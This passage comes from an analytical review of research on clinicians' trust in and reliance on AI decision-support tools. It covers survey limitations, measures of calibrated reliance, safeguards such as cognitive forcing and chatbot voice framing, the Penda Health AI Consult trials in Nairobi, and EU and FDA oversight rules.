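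This overlap helps explain why initial trust had an implausible negative weight in the study's equation. When factors are nearly interchangeable, small chance variations in the data determine how much weight each one gets. However, one general feeling cannot explain all of the Gansu results. If it did, the ratings of people who intended to use AI should have differed from those of people who did not, but they were almost the same.

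### Mediation at a single point in time

Several surveys describe a chain in which one belief changes another, which then changes intention. Choudhury found that clinicians who expected more from the transfusion program saw less risk in it (a weight of −0.49), and that those who saw less risk were more willing to use it (−0.34). Multiplying the two weights gives an indirect effect of 0.17.

The chain could also run the other way. Clinicians might first decide to use the program, perhaps because their colleagues do, then persuade themselves that it is safe, and finally come to expect more from it. If the correlations along the chain are −0.49 and −0.34, the correlation between its two ends is again 0.17. A one-time survey cannot distinguish the two orders, and neither can the statistical significance of the indirect effect, which is the same in both.

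The same doubt applies to the finding that poor support lowers clinicians' intention to use AI by making it seem less useful and harder to use. Dingel and colleagues estimated these indirect effects at 0.20 and 0.21. But a clinician who already considers a program useless may never look for the help desk and may report that there is none. To test whether support changes beliefs, researchers would have to improve it in some clinics and measure beliefs before and after.

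### Who answers

People who are interested in AI are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. The *ROECSG report* describes a survey of 80 people who work in radiation oncology in the United States, 85% of whom used AI. The researchers suggest the figure was so high because they recruited through professional meetings and mailing lists. If only half of the profession used AI, a figure of 85% would mean that users were nearly six times as likely as non-users to respond.

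Employers can also influence who answers and what they say. In the tumour survey, 176 of the 307 people came from the cancer centre that had developed the program. In Gansu, Zhu and colleagues reached hospital staff through the networks of senior clinicians. Social influence, which includes the opinions of senior staff, was the only significant predictor of intention in that study. The finding may be correct, but recruiting staff through their superiors is a poor way to measure how much those superiors' opinions matter.

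These samples include few rural clinicians. Even the surveys from Alberta and the US Veterans Health Administration, which compared rural and urban clinicians, had only 17 and 53 rural participants. If 50% of one group and 60% of the other trusted AI, researchers would need about 385 people in each group, more than the number of clinicians in many rural districts, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

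### Why a trust score cannot show calibration

A larger and more representative survey would still not show whether clinicians trust the right advice. Calibrated reliance depends on how often clinicians follow correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice, and a single score cannot determine both rates. Suppose two nurses each sincerely rate their trust in a program at 5 out of 7. Both follow 90% of its correct advice, but one also follows 90% of its wrong advice, while the other follows only 20% of it.

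Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) measured trust, confidence and accuracy in the same study, *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*. Their program, AICare, estimates the risk that a kidney patient will die within a year or that a pregnant woman will give birth early. It shows how the risk has changed over time and which test results influenced it, and a language model adds a written summary. Sixteen clinicians and trainees at three sites in China each assessed five real cases with AICare and five with an ordinary record. Trust in AICare averaged 5.18 out of 7.

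| | Ordinary record | AICare | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, 16 participants (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.71 | 0.018 |
| Accuracy, 8 participants | 62.5% | 72.5% | 0.619 |
| Accuracy, 5 senior clinicians | 56.0% | 80.0% | 0.253 |
| Accuracy, 3 junior clinicians | 73.3% | 60.0% | 0.580 |

Participants became more confident with AICare, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Correct answers rose from 25 to 29 out of 40 overall, and fell by two among the junior clinicians. These figures cover only eight people at one hospital, so they do not show that AICare fails to help. But a questionnaire alone would have shown fairly high trust and rising confidence, and a hospital could easily have taken both as signs of better decisions.

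The trust scores are also a poor guide to who checked the program's reasoning. Senior clinicians trusted AICare slightly more than junior ones did (5.37 versus 4.94). But in screen recordings of 12 participants, the senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve 2.1 times on average, and the junior ones 0.6 times. If researchers had used high trust to identify people at risk of overreliance, they would have picked the group that checked more.

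Zhu, Sui and colleagues could not calculate the two reliance rates because participants saw different cases with and without AICare, so there was no record of what a clinician thought of a case before seeing the program's estimate. Schemmer and colleagues did record participants' initial judgments in an experiment with hotel reviews, and found only weak links between trust and the two rates. If clinicians are similar, a trust score is almost useless for predicting how a person will handle a particular piece of advice, though the link may be stronger among doctors who use a program every day.

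### Better measures and what they cost

Researchers can measure reliance more directly than with a questionnaire, but each method takes time that a small clinic may not have. The times below are rough estimates for a clinic with three nurses and 40 patients a day.

| Measure | What it adds | Approximate cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | When nurses open the program and what they do next | An hour a month to export and read them | Whether the advice was right, and why nurses ignored it |
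| A first judgement before the advice | Whether the advice changed the nurse's mind | 13 minutes a day, at 20 seconds per patient | The right answer, which someone still has to establish |
| Written cases with known errors | Both reliance rates | Three hours for 20 cases per nurse, plus an expert to write them | How nurses behave with real patients |
| Repeated measures over months | Whether intentions turn into use, and which belief changes first | Three hours for four short questionnaires per nurse | Nurses who leave, each of them a third of the sample |

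Logs are the easiest to collect because the software can record them automatically. In a clinic with three nurses, however, someone reading even an anonymous log can work out who ignored the advice. Nurses who worry about this may open the program only to be seen using it, so the clinic should agree beforehand on who can read the log.

Recording a first judgement gives the best evidence from real care, but it requires many patients. In the earlier example, the nurse is right for 60% of patients and the program for 80%. The nurse is right and the program is wrong for 12% of patients. To estimate how often she keeps her correct answer in these cases, to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 100 of them. That requires about 800 patients, which is how many the clinic sees in 20 days.

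Finding out whether the nurse or the program was right takes longer. If the only question is whether a patient needs to go to hospital, researchers have to follow up only the roughly 350 of the 800 patients on whom the nurse and the program disagreed. At ten minutes per telephone call, that is nearly 60 hours of work. Twenty clinics could share it at about three hours each, but some patients would also need a test that can't be done by telephone.

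Written cases avoid this problem because the researchers know the answers in advance. They can include as many errors as they need without putting a patient at risk. But nurses who know they are being tested may look for mistakes more carefully than they would at the end of a shift. With ten wrong recommendations per nurse, the result for a clinic is also uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way, so a single clinic can conclude little from its own score.

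Questionnaires are the easiest way to learn things that only clinicians can report. If a nurse never uses an AI advice program, the usage log cannot show whether she has never heard of it, fears a lawsuit or has no time, but she can answer that in a minute. Surveys can also show how common each problem is if enough people reply, and a health authority can run one before it buys anything.

Researchers would get more useful answers by asking a nurse how many of a program's next 100 alerts she expects to be correct than by asking whether she trusts it. They could then compare her estimate with the clinic's records. If she answers 80 and the true figure is 14, she trusts the program too much. A nurse who answers 15 has a realistic view of it, although she might score as a sceptic on an ordinary trust scale.

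## How safeguards against overreliance affect use

If a nurse trusts a program too much, her clinic can tell her how often the program is wrong. It can also change how the program presents advice so that she has to think before accepting it. Such safeguards usually take time or effort, and acceptance models predict that people use a tool less when it takes more effort. A safeguard may therefore protect patients from wrong advice but also deprive them of some correct advice.

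### Less overreliance, lower ratings

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) were among the first to measure this trade-off. They tested cognitive forcing functions, design features that interrupt quick, automatic judgement at the moment of decision. For each photographed meal, 199 members of the public recruited online picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

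Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or they had to click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
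| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance but reversed less than half of the drop in performance that wrong suggestions caused. People with no AI still did much better on the meals where the suggestions were wrong.

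Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. They based this mainly on correlations. People who trusted the AI more, or were keener to use the system, did worse when it was wrong. The two kinds of design differed significantly in complexity, but the differences in average trust and preference were small and not statistically significant. A trade-off between reducing overreliance and pleasing users is plausible, but this experiment is modest evidence for it.

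The table also implies a cost that the ratings don't capture. Accuracy over all meals hardly changed, so people with forcing designs must have done slightly worse when the AI was right:

$$\text{Shown at once: } \frac{0.56 - 0.25 \times 0.08}{0.75} = 0.72$$

$$\text{Forcing designs: } \frac{0.57 - 0.25 \times 0.27}{0.75} = 0.67$$

Their accuracy rose 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and fell about 5 when it was right. On these figures, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. The 5-point loss could be due to chance, so this threshold is very rough.

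Forcing may also help some people more than others. On the full task, which included finding the best replacement, it clearly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later experiment, with 373 participants, on AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In that experiment, three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

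### Deciding first, waiting and choosing

A clinician who decides before seeing the advice can compare it with her own view. Deciding first would have been easy for doctors in Pinggu, because they had usually settled on a diagnosis by the time they finished typing. It is harder for a nurse who has no idea what is wrong and wants the program's help to start thinking.

People can also stick with their first answer. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with hotel reviews, all participants who received no explanations answered before seeing the AI's advice, and they switched to the AI's correct answer only about 30% of the time. Deciding first therefore suits clinicians who accept too much advice better than those who already reject most of it. It may also lower clinicians' trust in the AI, because they notice every disagreement but often never learn who was right.

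A forced pause is meant to give a clinician time to form her own view, though she may spend it on another patient. Penda Health's developers wanted to shorten the wait instead. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports that they watched clinicians at work, found AI Consult too slow, and rebuilt it to respond in under three seconds on average. They also added a green tick for "no concerns", because without one clinicians kept waiting in case an alert was coming. During the pause in the 2021 experiment, people saw a false message that the AI was processing the image. A clinician who discovered a staged delay like this would have good reason to trust the software's makers less.

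Lack of time is the obvious objection to both safeguards. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) examines what ophthalmologists think of measures against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

A third approach is to make the advice less prescriptive, so that the clinician has to choose. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested this on 228 US critical care physicians in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Each physician decided how to treat up to six complicated written cases, one of them without AI. Five sepsis experts had already scored every possible treatment.

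| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The most prescriptive format, a single recommendation, did best. Physicians who saw it made significantly better decisions than those who saw options to avoid, although no format differed significantly from having no AI.

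When the single recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a treatment close to it, with slightly more or less fluid or medication. These treatments were optimal far more often than those further from the recommendation. Physicians who saw several options picked from the list about as often when it was poor as when it was good. One comment was "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." The extra options may have drawn attention away from the patient.

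This is better evidence than the meal experiment for how clinicians behave, but the participants were specialists who took a median of 106 seconds per case and had no patients waiting. A village nurse may not know enough about sepsis to correct a poor recommendation.

### Explanations, displayed confidence and training

An explanation can protect a clinician from overreliance only if she can check it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem alone. A nurse can easily check a warning that names two clashing drugs by looking them up, but she can't easily check a coloured patch on a chest X-ray because she lacks the skill to judge whether it matters. This may be why explanations did not protect the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment from biased models.

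The format of AI advice also matters. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in which radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

Explanations tend to make advice seem more useful and trustworthy, even when it is wrong. Acceptance models therefore predict that explanations will increase use, but a hospital should not take that increase as a sign that the explanations are reducing overreliance.

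Clinicians can use displayed confidence to decide which advice to doubt. In their trial, Qazi and colleagues displayed both the language model's usual accuracy and a colour indicating its confidence in each case.

Suppose a program gives advice on 100 patients and is right for 80. It marks 70 answers as confident, of which 65 are right, and 30 as doubtful, of which 15 are right. A nurse who is right 60% of the time on her own follows the confident answers and uses her own judgement for the rest:

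$$65 + 0.6 \times 30 = 83$$

This is slightly better than the 80 she would get right by following every answer. But if the markings are unrelated to accuracy, both groups of answers are 80% right, and the same strategy gets 56 + 18 = 74 right. Confidence scores that a developer tested on complete hospital records could mislead clinicians in this way at a clinic with no laboratory.

Accurate confidence scores can also discourage use. In Pinggu, scores as low as 30% put doctors off, though these may have accurately reflected the program's uncertainty.

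Training does not lengthen visits, and it can make software easier to use. But the physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had 20 hours of training and still did worse when given flawed advice. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on diagnosis without AI in which measures applied at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching did. For a rural doctor who sees 75 patients a day for three minutes each, 20 hours of training also takes as much time as more than five days of consultations.

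### Who the advice seems to come from

Wording can act as a safeguard without adding a step. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, studied 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, who had never used a chatbot based on a language model. The researchers showed them pictures of four chatbots that gave the same information in different voices:

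- a neutral voice that simply stated the advice
- a voice that reported what most health workers in the area do
- a friendly voice that told the story of a named colleague
- an official voice that cited health department guidelines

Each woman compared the chatbots in pairs. She then read four pieces of advice, some right and some wrong, and said whether she would follow each one. Some questions were routine, such as when to give a vaccine. Others were harder, such as what to do when a mother wants to give birth in a health facility but her family objects. Combining the two kinds of question gives these results:

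| Voice | Share of comparisons won | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague's story | 87% | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| What most colleagues do | 59% | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) |
| Neutral | 36% | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) |
| Health department | 18% | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The women liked the colleague's story best and followed almost all of its advice, right or wrong. They liked the official voice least, but it was the only one that substantially helped them tell right advice from wrong. As a good safeguard should, it did this without making them reject more correct advice.

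A health authority that chose among the four chatbots by staff preference would have picked the most dangerous one. With the official voice, the problem is instead that staff may stop consulting the chatbot. One woman said it felt "like it was checking me instead of helping me."

An official voice made people more critical, although authority might be expected to make them obey. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that the formal tone slowed the women down. One said that when an answer "came in that official style I slowed down and compared."

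Another explanation is that the questions came from the government's training course. A false health department rule would contradict a real one the women had learned, whereas a story about a colleague who gave up on a stubborn family could easily be true. If so, the official voice may offer no protection on subjects outside their training, where they need advice most. The numbers are also small, and the women were judging pictures of a conversation rather than treating patients.

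Wadhwa and colleagues propose a chatbot that uses a friendly voice for general questions and an official voice for decisions such as doses and referrals, but they did not test the idea. The official voice would be dishonest unless the health department had approved the answers.

### Thirty seconds per patient

Even short checks add up in a busy clinic. Doctors in Pinggu typically saw 75 patients a day. At that rate, a 30-second check on every case takes 37.5 minutes a day, enough time to see 12 patients at three minutes per visit. Checking one case in five takes 7.5 minutes, about the length of two to three visits.

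The clinic then has to decide which fifth to check. Suppose the program gives advice on all 75 patients and is wrong for 15 of them. The low-confidence row assumes, as in the earlier example, that half of the doubtful answers are wrong. The disagreement row assumes, as in the example of the 1,000 patients, that the clinician is right 60% of the time and that her errors are independent of the program's.

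| Cases checked | Number | Minutes a day | Wrong advice checked | Wrong advice not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75 | 37.5 | 15 | 0 |
| A random fifth | 15 | 7.5 | 3 | 12 |
| A fifth with low confidence | 15 | 7.5 | 7 or 8 | 7 or 8 |
| All disagreements | 33 | 16.5 | 9 | 6 |

Checking the cases where the program's confidence is low finds more errors than checking at random, but it misses errors made with high confidence. Checking the cases where the clinician and the program disagree covers every case in which she was right and the program was wrong. She also made the six remaining errors, and another 30 seconds of thought is unlikely to reveal them. Checking disagreements takes more than twice as long as checking a fifth of the cases, and she has to record her own view of every patient first.

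A clinic could also choose which advice to check by how much harm an error could do. Checking every recommendation to send home a patient with chest pain might find only one error a month, but that error could kill someone. This approach would miss more common, milder mistakes, such as needless antibiotics.

In Pinggu the choice may be simpler, because most patients came for a refill or a referral and only about a fifth, or 15, had a problem to diagnose. Checking only those 15 takes 7.5 minutes, but it would miss a patient whose usual tablets have become unsafe, for instance because of failing kidneys.

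Targeted checks can also distort a clinician's view of a program. If she checks only doubtful answers, half the answers she checks are wrong, even though the program is right for 80% of her patients. Using three of her 15 daily checks on random cases would give her a fairer picture. Over 20 working days, she would check 60 random cases, enough to estimate the program's accuracy to within about 10 percentage points if someone can establish the right answers.

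### Alerts only when the system disagrees

AI Consult's background checks safeguard against overreliance with less effort from the clinician. She decides first, without any extra steps, and can usually continue working. A yellow bell marks moderate concerns, which she can ignore. A red alert opens a window that she has to acknowledge, but she can then leave her decision unchanged.

Penda and OpenAI tested this version in 15 Nairobi clinics from January to April 2025. In each clinic, they gave the tool to about half of the clinicians, chosen at random. For the others, it ran invisibly and recorded the alerts it would have shown. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated 5,666 of the visits.

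During the first month, clinicians received training but little other encouragement. They left a red alert unresolved at the end of 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as clinicians who could not see the alerts. Penda then began what it calls active deployment. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits, managers coached clinicians individually, and each clinician learned how her rate of unresolved alerts compared with her peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

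| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction with active support |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

Support was probably not the only reason for the improvement, because Penda also made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts during the first month. Still, the results are a warning to any health authority that plans to install such software without supporting the clinicians who use it.

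Clinicians seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but not among those who couldn't. But the least responsive tenth of clinicians left more alerts unresolved towards the end of the study.

Penda's target of a low rate of unresolved alerts measures compliance rather than good judgement. Among visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, the physicians found a significant diagnostic error in 46%. In the other 54%, the clinician may have been right to leave the alert unresolved. Pressing clinicians to bring their rate down to zero could teach them to follow alerts even when their own judgement is sound.

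The tool can also mislead clinicians when it raises no concerns. When its last response was green, the physicians still found an error in 21% of diagnoses and 34% of treatments. These rates are approximate because the physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. A clinician who takes the green tick as proof that she is right would be overrelying on the tool even if she never accepted its advice.

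The tool also lengthened the median visit from 13.0 to 16.4 minutes. An extra 3.4 minutes for each of 75 patients would add more than four hours to a doctor's day. But the later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues found a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay may not be inevitable.

That trial began four days after the first study ended and added no incentives to follow the alerts. Clinicians seldom followed them in full, but the odds that experts judged a diagnosis or treatment plan appropriate were still about 70% higher with the tool.

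It is less clear whether patients benefited. After adjustment, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. One of the researchers told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment rarely fails in primary care.

Agweyu and colleagues point out that Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, so a clinic with lower standards might gain more from the tool. A remote public clinic would also lack the champions, coaches and engineers who made it work in Nairobi.

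### Deeper underuse or earned trust

Critics of safeguards can argue that many clinicians already wholly or partly disregard good advice, as they did in the Kenyan trial, and that more friction would be a poor remedy. *SimClinician* (2025) cites evidence that physicians under mental strain are more likely to reject an algorithm's advice, sometimes to their patients' detriment. Rural clinicians with full waiting rooms are often under such strain.

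The example of the 1,000 patients shows when the critics are right. Suppose a safeguard makes a nurse keep her own correct answer 20 percentage points more often, but adopt the program's correct answer 10 points less often. The change in the number of right decisions is:

$$\text{80\% program: } 0.20 \times 120 - 0.10 \times 320 = -8$$

$$\text{60\% program: } 0.20 \times 240 - 0.10 \times 240 = +24$$

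The same safeguard is slightly harmful where the program is accurate and clearly helpful where the program is inaccurate. A hospital with complete records could reasonably do without it, while a clinic that cannot supply the data the program needs has more reason to adopt it. This assumes that all errors matter equally. If the errors the safeguard prevents are the fatal ones, it may be worth having in both places.

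Wadhwa and colleagues argue that overreliance is worse than rejecting correct advice, because a health worker who rejects it falls back on usual care. That is reassuring only where usual care is good, and in Luohe, primary care providers correctly diagnosed a quarter of the simulated patients.

Safeguards may reduce use less than critics fear. In the employee data that Venkatesh and colleagues analysed, the total effect of ease of use on intention was about 0.23 after three months. If a safeguard lowered perceived ease by half a standard deviation, intention would fall by about 0.12 standard deviations. A rise of only a fifth of a standard deviation in perceived usefulness would offset this. The effect on use therefore depends on whether clinicians see the safeguard as part of what makes the program useful or as an obstacle to using it.

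Defenders of safeguards expect them to encourage use. A nurse who sees where a program fails can stop doubting it everywhere else, and her trust then rests on evidence. Penda's experience gives this some support. Its staff explained the tool's limitations openly, and clinicians acted on more alerts afterwards. In the first two weeks, about 13% of the ratings clinicians gave to individual responses were negative. After Penda adjusted the tool, the weekly figure was between 4% and 7%. But clinicians rated only one response in eight, and nobody tested the effect of openness separately from coaching and peer pressure.

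Visible errors can also destroy trust, as happened with some of the Norwegian hospital staff, who came to doubt AI in general after using a poor system. Losing trust in a bad program is justified, and it means the safeguard has worked. But clinicians need to see a good program's successes as well as its failures, and those who already have strong doubts may not use it long enough to see both.

### What the law asks

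Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI, a category that includes much diagnostic software. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Under another article, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

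These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment now in force has moved many high-risk obligations from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Verdantix's *The EU AI Act Omnibus* gives the date as 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't* lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

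On 6 January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced its 2022 guidance on decision support with a revised version, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes. The guidance interprets the law that exempts some software from regulation as a medical device. The exemption still requires that clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation, a condition Covington describes.

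Lawyers emphasise different parts of the FDA's revision. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed a discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions, which had affected whether software counted as merely supporting a clinician. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* reports that the FDA still regulates software for time-critical decisions as a device and still warns about automation bias. Both accounts can be correct if the FDA dropped automation bias and urgency from one condition and kept them under another.

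Neither set of rules requires a pause, a first judgement or any other specific safeguard. Both also put most of the burden on developers and institutions, so a nurse who is too busy to check the advice does not break them. But both rely on someone being able to review the advice, and in a one-nurse clinic the nurse is the only person there to do it.

A rural clinician can judge whether to override the program's advice when she can verify the basis for it, such as a drug interaction or a missing temperature reading. Having the authority to override the program does not help her when it gives a risk score that depends on patterns in thousands of records, or a diagnosis that only a scan would confirm, because she has no way to tell when she should reject the advice.

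A doctor at a district hospital could take on part of the work by reviewing each clinic's 60 random cases a month. At five minutes per case, this would take five hours a month per clinic. The nurse would learn how often the program is wrong for patients like hers, though usually too late to help the patients in the sample.
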